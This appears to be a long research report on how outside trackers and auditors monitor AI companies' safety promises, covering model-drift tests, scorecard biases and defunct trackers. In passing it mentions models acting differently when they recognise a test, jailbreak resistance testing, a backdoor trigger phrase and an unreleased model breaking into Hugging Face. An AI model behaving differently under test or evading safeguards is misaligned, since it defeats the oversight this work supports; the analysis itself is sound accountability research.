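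The auditor reports a change when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable risk of a false alarm, so a 5% risk requires a stake of 20. The auditor can check the stake after every prompt and stop once it reaches the threshold. With an ordinary statistical test, checking repeatedly would make a false alarm more likely, but here the 5% limit applies to the whole series of checks, however long.

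Richter and colleagues tried the test on small versions of three open-weight models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They retrained each one to remove its safeguards and saved ten altered versions. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself.

Researchers also retrained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, and it became more toxic each time. One version, whose tasks included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer could therefore make a model less safe by accident, without changing any policy text that a tracker would record.

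The test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden phrase that switches off a model's safeguards. It also needs a reliable scoring program, which exists for toxicity but is much harder to build for deception. And an outside auditor needs the original model's answers for comparison, which are unavailable if the company has withdrawn the model and nobody saved them.

### Models that change under the same name

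Saving answers isn't enough if a model's name no longer identifies what people are using. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run used 216 founder profiles, 25 times each.

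After a year, Facchini could repeat the test on only one of the four original models under the same name and through the same service. Providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service used for the first test. The remaining model was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which buyers might reasonably expect to stay the same. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, the overall pattern of its preferences had changed (p = 0.005).

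In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, the difference was about €13,000. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the spread of the amounts, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Founders with French names had received more than founders with white American names in 2025, but a year later they no longer did.

The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any one of these differences. None of the individual changes remained statistically significant under Facchini's strictest test, which allowed for the small number of names. But when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite advantage was 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026. The drop over the year was much larger than the difference between those two runs.

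The cause is unclear. OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini hadn't saved the technical label that came with each response in 2025, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code used to send the requests. Google provided a clearer case in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It documented the switch, but a customer who didn't read the documentation could easily have relied on old tests of the earlier model.

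Facchini also found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they can edit at any time. The study recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, and that auditors repeat their tests whenever the model changes. If Google had identified the version in Deep Think's responses, users might have known on the first day whether it was running on Gemini 3 Pro.

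### Concordia AI's tests of fifteen developers

Concordia AI publishes a newsletter on Chinese AI safety and also runs a broader monitoring platform. The platform tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It scores what the models can do and how well their safeguards work, and calculates a risk index for each area.

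In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Developers differed widely. The GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in every area. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, the risks rose and then fell in every area except loss of control. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose sharply for Tencent's Hunyuan models. None of the five main English-language trackers lists Tencent, so their readers would have had no warning about Hunyuan.

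The platform runs MASK, the test in xAI's framework, so outsiders can check a promise about MASK even if a company stops publishing its results. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, where a higher score means greater honesty, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI also tried 31 methods of getting around the models' safeguards, and only 40% of the models scored above 80 for resisting them.

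Concordia AI's platform mainly compares each developer's new models with its earlier ones. It can show that a developer's safeguards are weakening from one release to the next, but it could miss a change to a model that Concordia AI had already tested.

### What testing a model can't reveal

Outsiders can test only the models they can use. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so no public audit could have examined it beforehand. An audit also could not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the dispute depended on how OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company. That monitoring would not change the answers the model gave customers.

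A model may also change its behaviour if it recognises a test environment, as xAI acknowledged in its August 2025 framework. Auditors can reduce this problem by using realistic requests, but they can't rule it out.

Trackers cannot observe staffing either. OpenAI reported that red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI spent a tenth of that time on a later model, the model's answers to ordinary questions might look the same. Outsiders would find out only if OpenAI published the new figure or an employee told them.

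Security is even harder to check, because a realistic test would mean trying to steal the model. In the same framework that set the limit on lying, xAI stated that its security was good enough to stop a motivated attacker without government backing from stealing its critical model information. Anyone with access to Grok could check the limit on lying by running MASK, but questioning the model would not show whether the security claim was true.

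## What happens when the few people who run a tracker stop?

Reading policies and testing models work as monitoring only if someone keeps doing them. One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, ran AI Lab Watch, and he last updated the site on 15 September 2025. Later that month, Google published version 3 of its safety framework, which AI Lab Watch never scored.

### The end of AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims

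Besides its scorecard, AI Lab Watch had a newsletter and a page listing companies' commitments. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman called that page the best of the site's extra resources and intended to keep it up to date. Because the page was separate from the scorecard, it could include promises that didn't affect any company's score.

Stein-Perlman started a second site, AI Safety Claims, in 2025. There he examined the dangerous-capability tests described in companies' system cards and whether the results supported the companies' conclusions. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the announcement post, called the site approximately the only analysis of its kind. Among other criticisms, he wrote that OpenAI hadn't justified its claim that its models gave novices little help in creating biological threats. He planned to cover companies' safeguards too,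 and added a page on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that summer. The last update came on 1 September, a few months after the launch.

Stein-Perlman now researches where donors should give. Their profiles on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites, mention AI Lab Watch as past work but don't explain why it ended. In the 2024 launch post, Stein-Perlman wrote that they were spending most of their time on the site and that feedback would determine whether they continued or mostly dropped it. Their original goal had involved getting public attention, but weeks before the launch they had realised that this wasn't going to happen. They were also looking for an institution to host the project. Any of these could have contributed to the decision, more than a year later, to stop, but none is a stated reason for it.

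Larks ended a similar project, a yearly review of AI safety organisations, after six years because the work took too much time, conflicts of interest had built up, and large donors had made the advice less useful to small donors. More money would have solved only the first of these problems. Larks announced the decision in case someone else wanted to take over.

Nobody appears to have taken over either of Stein-Perlman's sites. In July 2026, FLI still listed both with their September 2025 dates. FLI has continued one part of AI Lab Watch, the record of companies' safety research, in its Index. The Index also grades companies on their tests for dangerous capabilities, which partly overlaps with AI Safety Claims.

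An abandoned tracker can mislead people who don't notice when it was last updated. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter still listed *AI Lab Watch* as active and weekly, nine months after its last issue. The tracker's final scorecard puts Meta at 5%, but Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in FLI's Index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Someone who used the old scores to compare the companies in late 2026 would have missed both changes.

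Some commitments also last longer than the trackers that record them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A reader of the launch post took this to mean about 20% of the company's budget. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later, so the amount could look quite small by 2027. The four years end in July 2027, almost two years after AI Lab Watch stopped, and anyone checking the promise then will need its exact wording.

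### Who does the work, and who pays for it?

Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch as a volunteer, at least at first, since the site launched without funding. The other main trackers belong to organisations, some of them very small.

When the Midas Project described its finances on Manifund, a site where small projects raise money, its founder, Tyler Johnston, was the only full-time employee. The group had worked through its first months on less than $25,000 and some volunteer help. In that time it co-led a petition against OpenAI and launched its campaign against Cognition, the coding start-up. Cognition responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, though Johnston didn't think the campaign had been strong enough yet. He reported having about $50,000 in the bank and some pending grants, which would last about a year.

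These figures date from before the Midas Project launched the Seoul Tracker, and the group's budget may have grown since. But a staff this small has little spare time for unexpected work, such as responding to the subpoena OpenAI sent the group in 2025.

Independence also limits who can fund a tracker. In later advice to donors, Stein-Perlman recommended the Midas Project partly because it had no money from the AI industry. Stein-Perlman described its funding gap as small and said the Midas Project couldn't take money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Stein-Perlman hopes that Anthropic's staff will fund the best charities once they can sell their shares. A tracker that accepted those donations would be taking money from people with a financial interest in a company it grades.

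FLI has much more money. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. FLI's account of its methods doesn't state what the Index costs, how many staff work on it, or whether the outside experts who grade the companies are paid. The Index is unlikely to end soon for lack of money, but FLI could still decide to spend the money on something else.

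SaferAI is somewhere in between. It has several researchers, so its ratings could probably survive one person's departure. The larger risk is that the work is so detailed that losing part of the team might force SaferAI to rate fewer companies or update its ratings less often.

### Why agreement between trackers can mislead

Because staff time is scarce, trackers sensibly reuse each other's work. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and it extended AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, adding newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman hadn't covered. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, helped FLI research whistleblowing policies.

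This saves a lot of work, but it makes agreement between the trackers less informative. Suppose two trackers each have a 10% chance of missing a policy that a company has published. If they search separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If the second tracker relies entirely on the first one's search, the chance is still 10%. A reader who sees both trackers report that the policy doesn't exist might be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

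FLI's grades and SaferAI's ratings agree closely. Among the five companies both cover, Anthropic ranks first in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The order is the same in FLI's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta. Some companies changed their frameworks between the two assessments, so the orders didn't have to match.

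The match is still some evidence that the ranking is right, because FLI's experts did their own grading and could have disagreed with SaferAI. It is much weaker evidence that SaferAI chose the right criteria or found all the relevant documents, since FLI used the same criteria and much of the same evidence. For example, if SaferAI's criteria overweight detailed writing, both trackers will probably overrate companies that write detailed policies.

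Trackers that work separately can still make the same mistake, because they all rely on the same company documents. If a system card misreports a test, every tracker that relies on the card will repeat the error. Independent tests of the model are better confirmation than another reading of the card.

Sharing also means that one tracker's closure can damage another. If SaferAI stopped, FLI would have to find another supplier for the evidence behind a sixth of each company's overall grade, collect that evidence itself, or use old material. It has already had to do this on a smaller scale with AI Lab Watch's research record.

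### How quickly do the remaining trackers record changes?

Companies have revised their policies several times since AI Lab Watch stopped. The table lists some of these changes and the first FLI edition that could have covered each one. It also includes two changes recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that automatically monitors the published terms and policies of 59 AI platforms.

| Change | Date | Next FLI edition or ConductAtlas entry | Delay |
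|---|---|---|---|
| Google publishes version 3 of its safety framework | September 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | Two to three months |
| xAI replaces its safety framework | 31 December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | Six months |
| Anthropic weakens its commitment to pause development | February 2026 | FLI, July 2026 | Four to five months |
| Google publishes version 3.1 of its framework | 17 April 2026 | FLI, July 2026 | Almost three months |
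| Mistral limits customers' right to object to new commercial terms | 25 September 2026 | ConductAtlas, 26 September 2026 | One day |
| Anthropic reorganises its usage policy | In force from 12 November 2026 | ConductAtlas, 9 October 2026 | None; recorded a month before it took effect |

FLI is slow because it publishes twice a year and gives its experts time to grade the evidence. The July edition included the most important change in the table, and FLI recommended that Anthropic reverse it. Axios coverage followed on 7 July. But FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so readers had to wait for the next edition to see how it judged later events.

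FLI takes longer to record some changes because it has no indicator for them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses of their models. According to FLI, they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, but the Index had no indicator for military use until the July 2026 edition.

In November 2026, METR's index of published policies was much more current than its detailed comparison of frameworks, which still analysed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company had replaced nine months earlier. Adding a link to the index takes minutes, but to update the comparison, someone has to read the whole new document and work out how it compares with eleven others.

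SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, about five months after Anthropic's revision. The Midas Project launched its Seoul Tracker in February 2025 intending to keep it up to date, but the date of any later update is unclear.

The Midas Project was much faster with its most prominent case. Within five days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, Fortune had published the group's accusation and OpenAI's reply. None of the better-funded scorecards could have covered it that quickly. If the Midas Project closed, FLI might eventually cover a case like this, but probably long after people had started using the model.

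### What automation can do

Software can already do part of this work. ConductAtlas checks companies' pages daily where it can, saves successive versions of their documents, describes what changed and labels each change by severity. It covers many companies that the main trackers leave out, such as the image generator Midjourney and the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and its archive is free to read.

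ConductAtlas's coverage of safety is much thinner. It lists safety frameworks among the documents it tracks, but none of the ten recent changes on its front page in October 2026 concerned one. Most were about privacy or commercial terms. It also marked five platforms, including Google DeepMind, as "Monitoring pending". Businesses pay ConductAtlas for alerts about their AI suppliers, and they may care more about who can use their data than about a safety framework's threshold for biological weapons. Paying customers could keep a monitor running longer than a volunteer project, but they also influence what it covers.

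The severity labels show how hard it is to automate judgement. In early October, the coding tool Cursor removed a statement that it didn't sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. ConductAtlas rated this "medium". Less than two weeks later, it gave the same rating to an update that changed the policy's date and its wording about payment information. A user who cares about privacy would probably consider the first change much more serious.

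Safety frameworks need even more interpretation. Software could easily detect that a company had replaced "will pause" with "may pause", and a language model could explain why this weakens the promise. A tracker could reasonably use an AI agent like Wan and colleagues' to draft its first assessment, as long as experts checked the result. But that agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, so a tracker that relied on it would be using Anthropic's product to judge Anthropic and its competitors.

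Automated trackers also need people to maintain them, though they take less time than manual ones. Companies move pages, rename policies and split one document into several. When xAI renamed its terms of service "SpaceXSI" in October 2026, ConductAtlas recorded the change correctly. A simpler program could have reported that the old document had disappeared, and someone would have had to notice the error.

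### Finding a host

An institution can keep a tracker going when its founder leaves. Ranking Digital Rights, which grades internet and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression, published its first ranking in 2015 and spent years inside New America, a Washington think tank. Its founder, Rebecca MacKinnon, left in 2021, and the project published new scorecards the following year. AI Lab Watch had no institution to keep it going.

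A host can pay staff, provide legal help and appoint a successor before the founder leaves. But having a host doesn't guarantee regular updates. The second edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index came out seven months after the first, and the third came out 19 months after that.

A host may also have reasons to avoid offending AI companies. A university might receive research money or free computing power from them, and a government body that tests models before release might depend on their cooperation. These conflicts are easier to manage if the host publishes its funding and can't change individual grades.

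A sensible arrangement would be for a university or nonprofit to maintain dated copies of every policy and a list of commitments, which smaller groups could use to investigate particular companies. If one of those groups closed, its successor wouldn't have to reconstruct years of deleted documents. FLI's Index and SaferAI's ratings would also be cheaper to produce.

### Leaving a record that someone else can use

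To give new companies comparable scores, someone who took over the scorecard would need to know what the existing scores mean. When Stein-Perlman launched the second version, a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Even Stein-Perlman, the original author, had rebuilt the content from scratch for that version instead of continuing the old series.

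A scorecard leaves out some of what its maintainer knows. Stein-Perlman believed that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would show this. Stein-Perlman warned readers about this limitation in several places on the site. A successor who copied only the numbers would lose these warnings and might trust the security scores too much.

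For each judgement, a tracker should save the company's exact words, a dated copy of the document, the criterion and the reason for the score. It should also give others permission to reuse the material. SaferAI already publishes its reasons, and FLI publishes its evidence. FLI was able to continue AI Lab Watch's research record because the original was public and a list of papers is fairly easy to extend. AI Lab Watch's list of commitments should be easy to extend too, but FLI's Index doesn't mention taking it over.

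New people do want to build trackers. *I'm looking for websites tracking the safety of the various frontier labs* mentions a grant application to create several. One would follow how companies carry out the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and another would assess how reliable the companies' safety tests are. The second is close to what AI Safety Claims did. A funder could ask an applicant like this to start from the existing AI Safety Claims site, and could set aside part of the grant for a final update and handover when the project ends.

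## How do the gaps distort conclusions about which firms keep their word?

The gaps hide a larger share of some companies' conduct than of others', which makes comparisons less reliable. Outsiders can see much more of what Anthropic does than of what Mistral does, so a tracker that ranks the two partly ranks them on how much they reveal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to estimate how much this affects a ranking.

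### What a score of zero means

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and gave one point for each indicator a company satisfied. They used only documents the companies had published, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with four points, or 13.3%.

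A company scores zero when the researchers find no document good enough to show that it kept its promise, even if it did. Salesforce, for example, had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence of what they had done.

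The scores for protecting model weights need particular caution because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Wang and colleagues write that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment and that the average was 17%. Their detailed results, however, give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. This leaves ten companies at zero, raises the average to 22.9%, and adds ten percentage points to Palantir's overall score.

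Companies could also score points for watermarking without doing any. Eight of the sixteen, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, got all four points for marking AI-generated images and audio because their main models don't produce either. Apple's models do, and it scored zero on all four. If Apple had never offered an image generator, it would have scored eight points instead of four for the same safety work.

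A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it had worked with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even if the company's other actions worked against them. They finished collecting evidence before Meta's standards for chatbot conversations with children leaked.

The scores also depend on judgement. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores before the team discussed the rest. Companies satisfied about half of the indicators, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, which puts the scorers roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. They initially disagreed on 117 scores, about seven per company, while a single indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic. Small differences in the ranking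 therefore mean very little.

### How visibility can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company keeps a share *k* of its promises, and outsiders can see what happened to a share *d* of all its promises. If kept and broken promises are equally easy to see, a scorecard that gives points only for visible successes shows *k* × *d*, and a list of violations shows (1 − *k*) × *d*. Both results depend on *d*, which measures the company's openness rather than its reliability.

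In the two examples in the table below, each firm makes 100 promises. Outsiders can see the outcomes of 90% of firm A's promises but only 40% of firm B's.

| Example | Firm | Promises kept | Visible successes | Visible violations | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is more reliable | A | 70 | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| B is more reliable | B | 80 | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| A is more reliable | A | 80 | 72 | 18 | 10 |
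| A is more reliable | B | 70 | 28 | 12 | 60 |

When B is more reliable, the scorecard wrongly ranks A above B, because A has almost twice as many visible successes. The violation list ranks them correctly but exaggerates the difference. A broke 1.5 times as many promises as B, but appears to have broken more than three times as many.

When A is more reliable, the scorecard ranks the two firms correctly, but the violation list makes A look worse. A has 18 visible violations and B has 12, although B broke more promises.

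Firm A has more successes and more violations in both examples, so a reader can't tell from either count alone which firm is more reliable. At these levels of visibility, even if B kept every promise, it would score higher than A on the scorecard only if A kept fewer than 44% of its own.

A tracker could correct for this by dividing a company's visible successes by the number of promises whose outcome is known:

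*kd* / (*kd* + (1 − *k*)*d*) = *k*

In the example where B is more reliable, this method correctly gives 80% for B (32 out of 40) and 70% for A (63 out of 90). The tracker has to record each promise as kept, broken or unknown. The method doesn't work with the White House scores, because a zero can mean either broken or unknown.

The correction also fails if companies reveal kept promises more readily than broken ones, as they probably do. Suppose B revealed half of its 80 kept promises but only a tenth of its 20 broken ones. Outsiders would see 40 kept promises and two broken ones, and conclude that B kept 95% of its promises.

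### How much could the missing evidence change?

A more cautious method is to calculate the worst case, in which a company broke every promise whose outcome is unknown, and the best case, in which it kept them all. When B is more reliable, the ranges are 63 to 73 kept promises for A and 32 to 92 for B. When A is more reliable, the ranges are 72 to 82 for A and 28 to 88 for B. The ranges overlap in both examples, so an outsider using this method would not rank the firms.

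The same calculation works for the White House scores. A company's published score is the minimum. The maximum is the score it would get if it had satisfied every indicator on which it scored zero, except the seven on public reporting. Any zeros on those seven stay, because a company can't keep a promise to publish something by doing it in private.

The table uses the detailed results from Wang and colleagues, in which Palantir and Scale AI score slightly higher than in the paper's main text. The last column shows which firms belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on the safety of advanced AI.

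| Company | Published score (minimum) | Maximum | Public reporting | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 93% | 5 of 7 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 97% | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 93% | 5 of 7 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | 97% | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 93% | 5 of 7 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | 97% | 6 of 7 | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | 97% | 6 of 7 | No |
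| Salesforce | 50% | 90% | 4 of 7 | No |
| Palantir | 47% | 87% | 3 of 7 | No |
| Cohere | 43% | 93% | 5 of 7 | No |
| Scale AI | 40% | 87% | 3 of 7 | No |
| Adobe | 37% | 87% | 3 of 7 | No |
| Inflection | 37% | 87% | 3 of 7 | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | 90% | 4 of 7 | No |
| Apple | 13% | 80% | 1 of 7 | No |

Only one ranking is certain among the 120 possible pairs of the sixteen companies. OpenAI scored at least 83% and Apple at most 80%, so OpenAI is ahead. Anthropic can't be behind Apple, but the two could be tied. Even Cohere, which scored 43%, could have kept a larger share of its promises than OpenAI.

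These ranges assume that every point was deserved, but Meta's point for protecting children may not have been. They are also too generous to the companies with low scores. Cohere would overtake OpenAI only if Cohere had done most of the things it didn't document and OpenAI had done few or none of its undocumented ones. That is possible but unlikely, so the published order is still some evidence of which companies are more reliable. But anyone who uses it to compare two companies also has to assume something about what each left undocumented.

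### Why do Frontier Model Forum members score higher?

The six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. A reader could easily conclude that the members are much better at keeping promises.

Wang and colleagues gave Frontier Model Forum members credit on two indicators for their membership: sharing information with other companies, and belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those indicators, members would average 72.6% and the other companies 42.1%, so this credit accounts for only about three points of the 34-point gap.

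The default points have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Seven of the ten non-members got full marks for watermarking because their main models don't make images or audio. Among the members, only Anthropic got them for that reason. Leaving out every indicator that a company passed by default, including Palantir's three for protecting model weights, lowers the non-members' average to 34% but keeps the members' at about 74%, which widens the gap to 40 points.

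Public reporting is a fairer comparison because all sixteen companies had promised to publish. Members scored 81% on the seven public reporting indicators and the others scored 54%, a gap of 27 points. On the remaining 23 indicators, the gap was 36 points. Differences in openness could explain the wider gap by making members look better on promises that companies could keep in private. But the gap on public reporting could also be narrower because some of those indicators are easy, such as describing what a model can do, which all sixteen companies did.

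Undocumented conduct could close the gap only if it differed a lot between the two groups. If the members did none of the things they left undocumented, the others would need to have done about 70% of theirs to catch up. If both groups did the same share, the members would stay ahead whatever that share was. The members therefore probably kept more of these promises on average, though nobody can work out the margin from company documents.

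A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company tried harder. The White House wrote the commitments for companies that develop powerful models, then asked companies with different businesses to sign nearly the same text. Wang and colleagues point out that promises to protect model weights make little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. They suggest that earlier signatories scored higher because the commitments fitted their businesses better. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, is an exception. It signed with the first group but scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed two months later.

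### Company size in environmental and social ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) examined ratings from the data company Thomson Reuters. Scores were higher for companies that were larger, had more resources for providing data, or had more data available. Drempetic and colleagues questioned whether this way of measuring sustainability gives larger companies an advantage.

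Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, possibly because the extra documents gave raters more facts to weigh differently. AI trackers could have the same problem. A longer safety framework would leave fewer unknowns, but SaferAI and FLI might still disagree about how much each clause is worth.

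The comparison with ESG ratings has limits. Size alone can't explain the White House scores, because Apple, one of the world's largest companies, came last, while the much smaller Anthropic came second. Whether a company employs people to write about the safety of its models probably matters more. ESG researchers can also compare a very large number of companies, which helps them separate the effect of size from other differences. Doing so is nearly impossible with sixteen companies, six of which belong to the same industry association.

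### xAI's fall in the FLI Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index provides a different kind of evidence because xAI answered its company survey for one edition but not the next. The table compares the two editions.

| Company | Winter 2025 rank and score | Answered survey | Summer 2026 rank and score | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2.67 | Yes | 1st, 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2.31 | Yes | 2nd, 2.28 | Yes |
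| Google DeepMind | 3rd, 2.08 | Yes | 3rd, 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 6th, 1.10 | No | 4th, 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 5th, 1.12 | Yes | 5th, 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8th, 0.98 | No | 6th, 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 4th, 1.17 | Yes | 7th, 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 7th, 1.02 | No | 8th, 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not included | – | 9th, 0.33 | No |

In both editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI left that group and Meta joined it.

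Answering a tracker's survey can raise a company's grade even if its conduct stays the same. In its assessment of whistleblowing policy quality, FLI gives zero points wherever it has no information. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 out of 10 in the edition whose survey it answered. Its score for protections specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8, although Meta told FLI that it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks. Meta may therefore have received credit for protections that its staff couldn't yet use.

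DeepSeek's scores make it doubtful that xAI's score fell because it skipped the survey. DeepSeek answered neither survey, and its overall score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's 0.52. xAI's biggest losses were in governance, where it dropped from D to F, and information sharing, where it dropped from C to D. DeepSeek also lost a full letter grade in both domains.

The direct penalty for not answering was probably small. Taking part in the survey is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If the graders weighted those ten indicators equally, going from the worst to the best possible mark for taking part would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07, which is less than the 0.22 gap between xAI and sixth-placed Alibaba Cloud. FLI also reused xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing, so xAI's score for the quality of its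 whistleblowing policy stayed at 1.0.

The indirect effect is harder to estimate. FLI's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI might have no such team, or it might have one that it has said little about. An answer to the survey could have helped the reviewers tell the difference.

xAI's conduct also counted against it. The reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material on a large scale and fake nude images of real people, including minors. But this can't directly explain most of the fall. FLI had already given xAI only 0.57 for current harms in 2025, so even a score of zero in that domain would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1. The reports may have made graders harsher in other domains.

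Two reviewers also left the panel between the editions and one joined, which could have changed the grades of companies with little evidence in their favour. FLI could make the survey's effect much clearer by asking graders to score each company twice, once without the survey answers and once with.

### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

A company that publishes more about its safety rules gives critics more to criticise. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened its commitment to pause development. FLI describes the change as a retreat from pausing unilaterally to considering a pause depending on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

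Anthropic wasn't the only company that retreated. FLI's reviewers say that OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta has also retreated. But FLI didn't give these companies equal attention. In its main recommendations, FLI asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats, but doesn't mention pausing in those for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's retreat is also the only one that a reviewer blamed for damaging other companies' frameworks.

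Some of this extra criticism may be fair. If Anthropic's original promise was clearer or stricter than the others, weakening it was a larger change. Other companies may also copy Anthropic because they see it as a leader on safety. But a clear promise is easier to compare with its replacement, so the same amount of backsliding would be more noticeable at Anthropic than at a company whose promise was always vague.

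Anthropic still had the best grade for safety frameworks in the same edition, rising from C+ to B-. The improvement may have been very small, because its earlier score of 2.65 was already close to a B-. Anthropic resembles firm A in the examples above, with the best scorecard result and the most conspicuous retreat. The grade and the criticism can both be right, because a framework can be more detailed than its competitors' and still contain a weaker promise than before.

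Military work shows a similar pattern. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI has committed to military use of its models "without ideological constraints". Yet according to FLI, Anthropic was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed. They had another reason to single it out, because its technology was reportedly linked to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

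It also matters whether a company has broken a promise or withdrawn it. The Seoul commitments allow publicly explained changes, so a published revision isn't necessarily a violation. But a tracker that looks only at current promises can reward companies for withdrawing them. Suppose a company has made ten promises and expects to break one. Withdrawing that promise in time would change its record from nine kept out of ten to nine out of nine.

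A tracker can prevent this by keeping withdrawn promises on the record and counting them separately from kept and broken ones. It would still miss a company that had privately decided never to pause on its own but, unlike Anthropic, had not told the public that it was dropping its promise. Outsiders would not know until the company reached the point at which it had promised to stop.

### When is silence itself a failure?

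Wang and colleagues respond well to the objection that they penalise companies for silence. The companies made their promises publicly, often say they support transparency, and decide for themselves what to publish, so a company is largely responsible if nobody can tell whether it kept its word. The researchers also argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or business. For each of the three indicators on protecting model weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that it had an insider-threat programme.

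This argument is strongest for public reporting, where a company breaks its promise by saying nothing. Those seven indicators also produce a different ranking from the overall one. Anthropic satisfied all seven, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia satisfied six. OpenAI, which came first overall, satisfied five, as did Cohere. Even here, a company could argue that it had never released a model that required a report, because the commitments covered only models above a certain level of capability.

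The argument is also fairly strong for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A bounty can attract only researchers who have heard of it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. But some programmes are private. Inflection ran a closed pilot, and Cohere described its invitation-only programme too briefly to earn a point. Even if we treat every zero on bounties as a real failure, the number of rankings in the table that are certain rises only from one to five.

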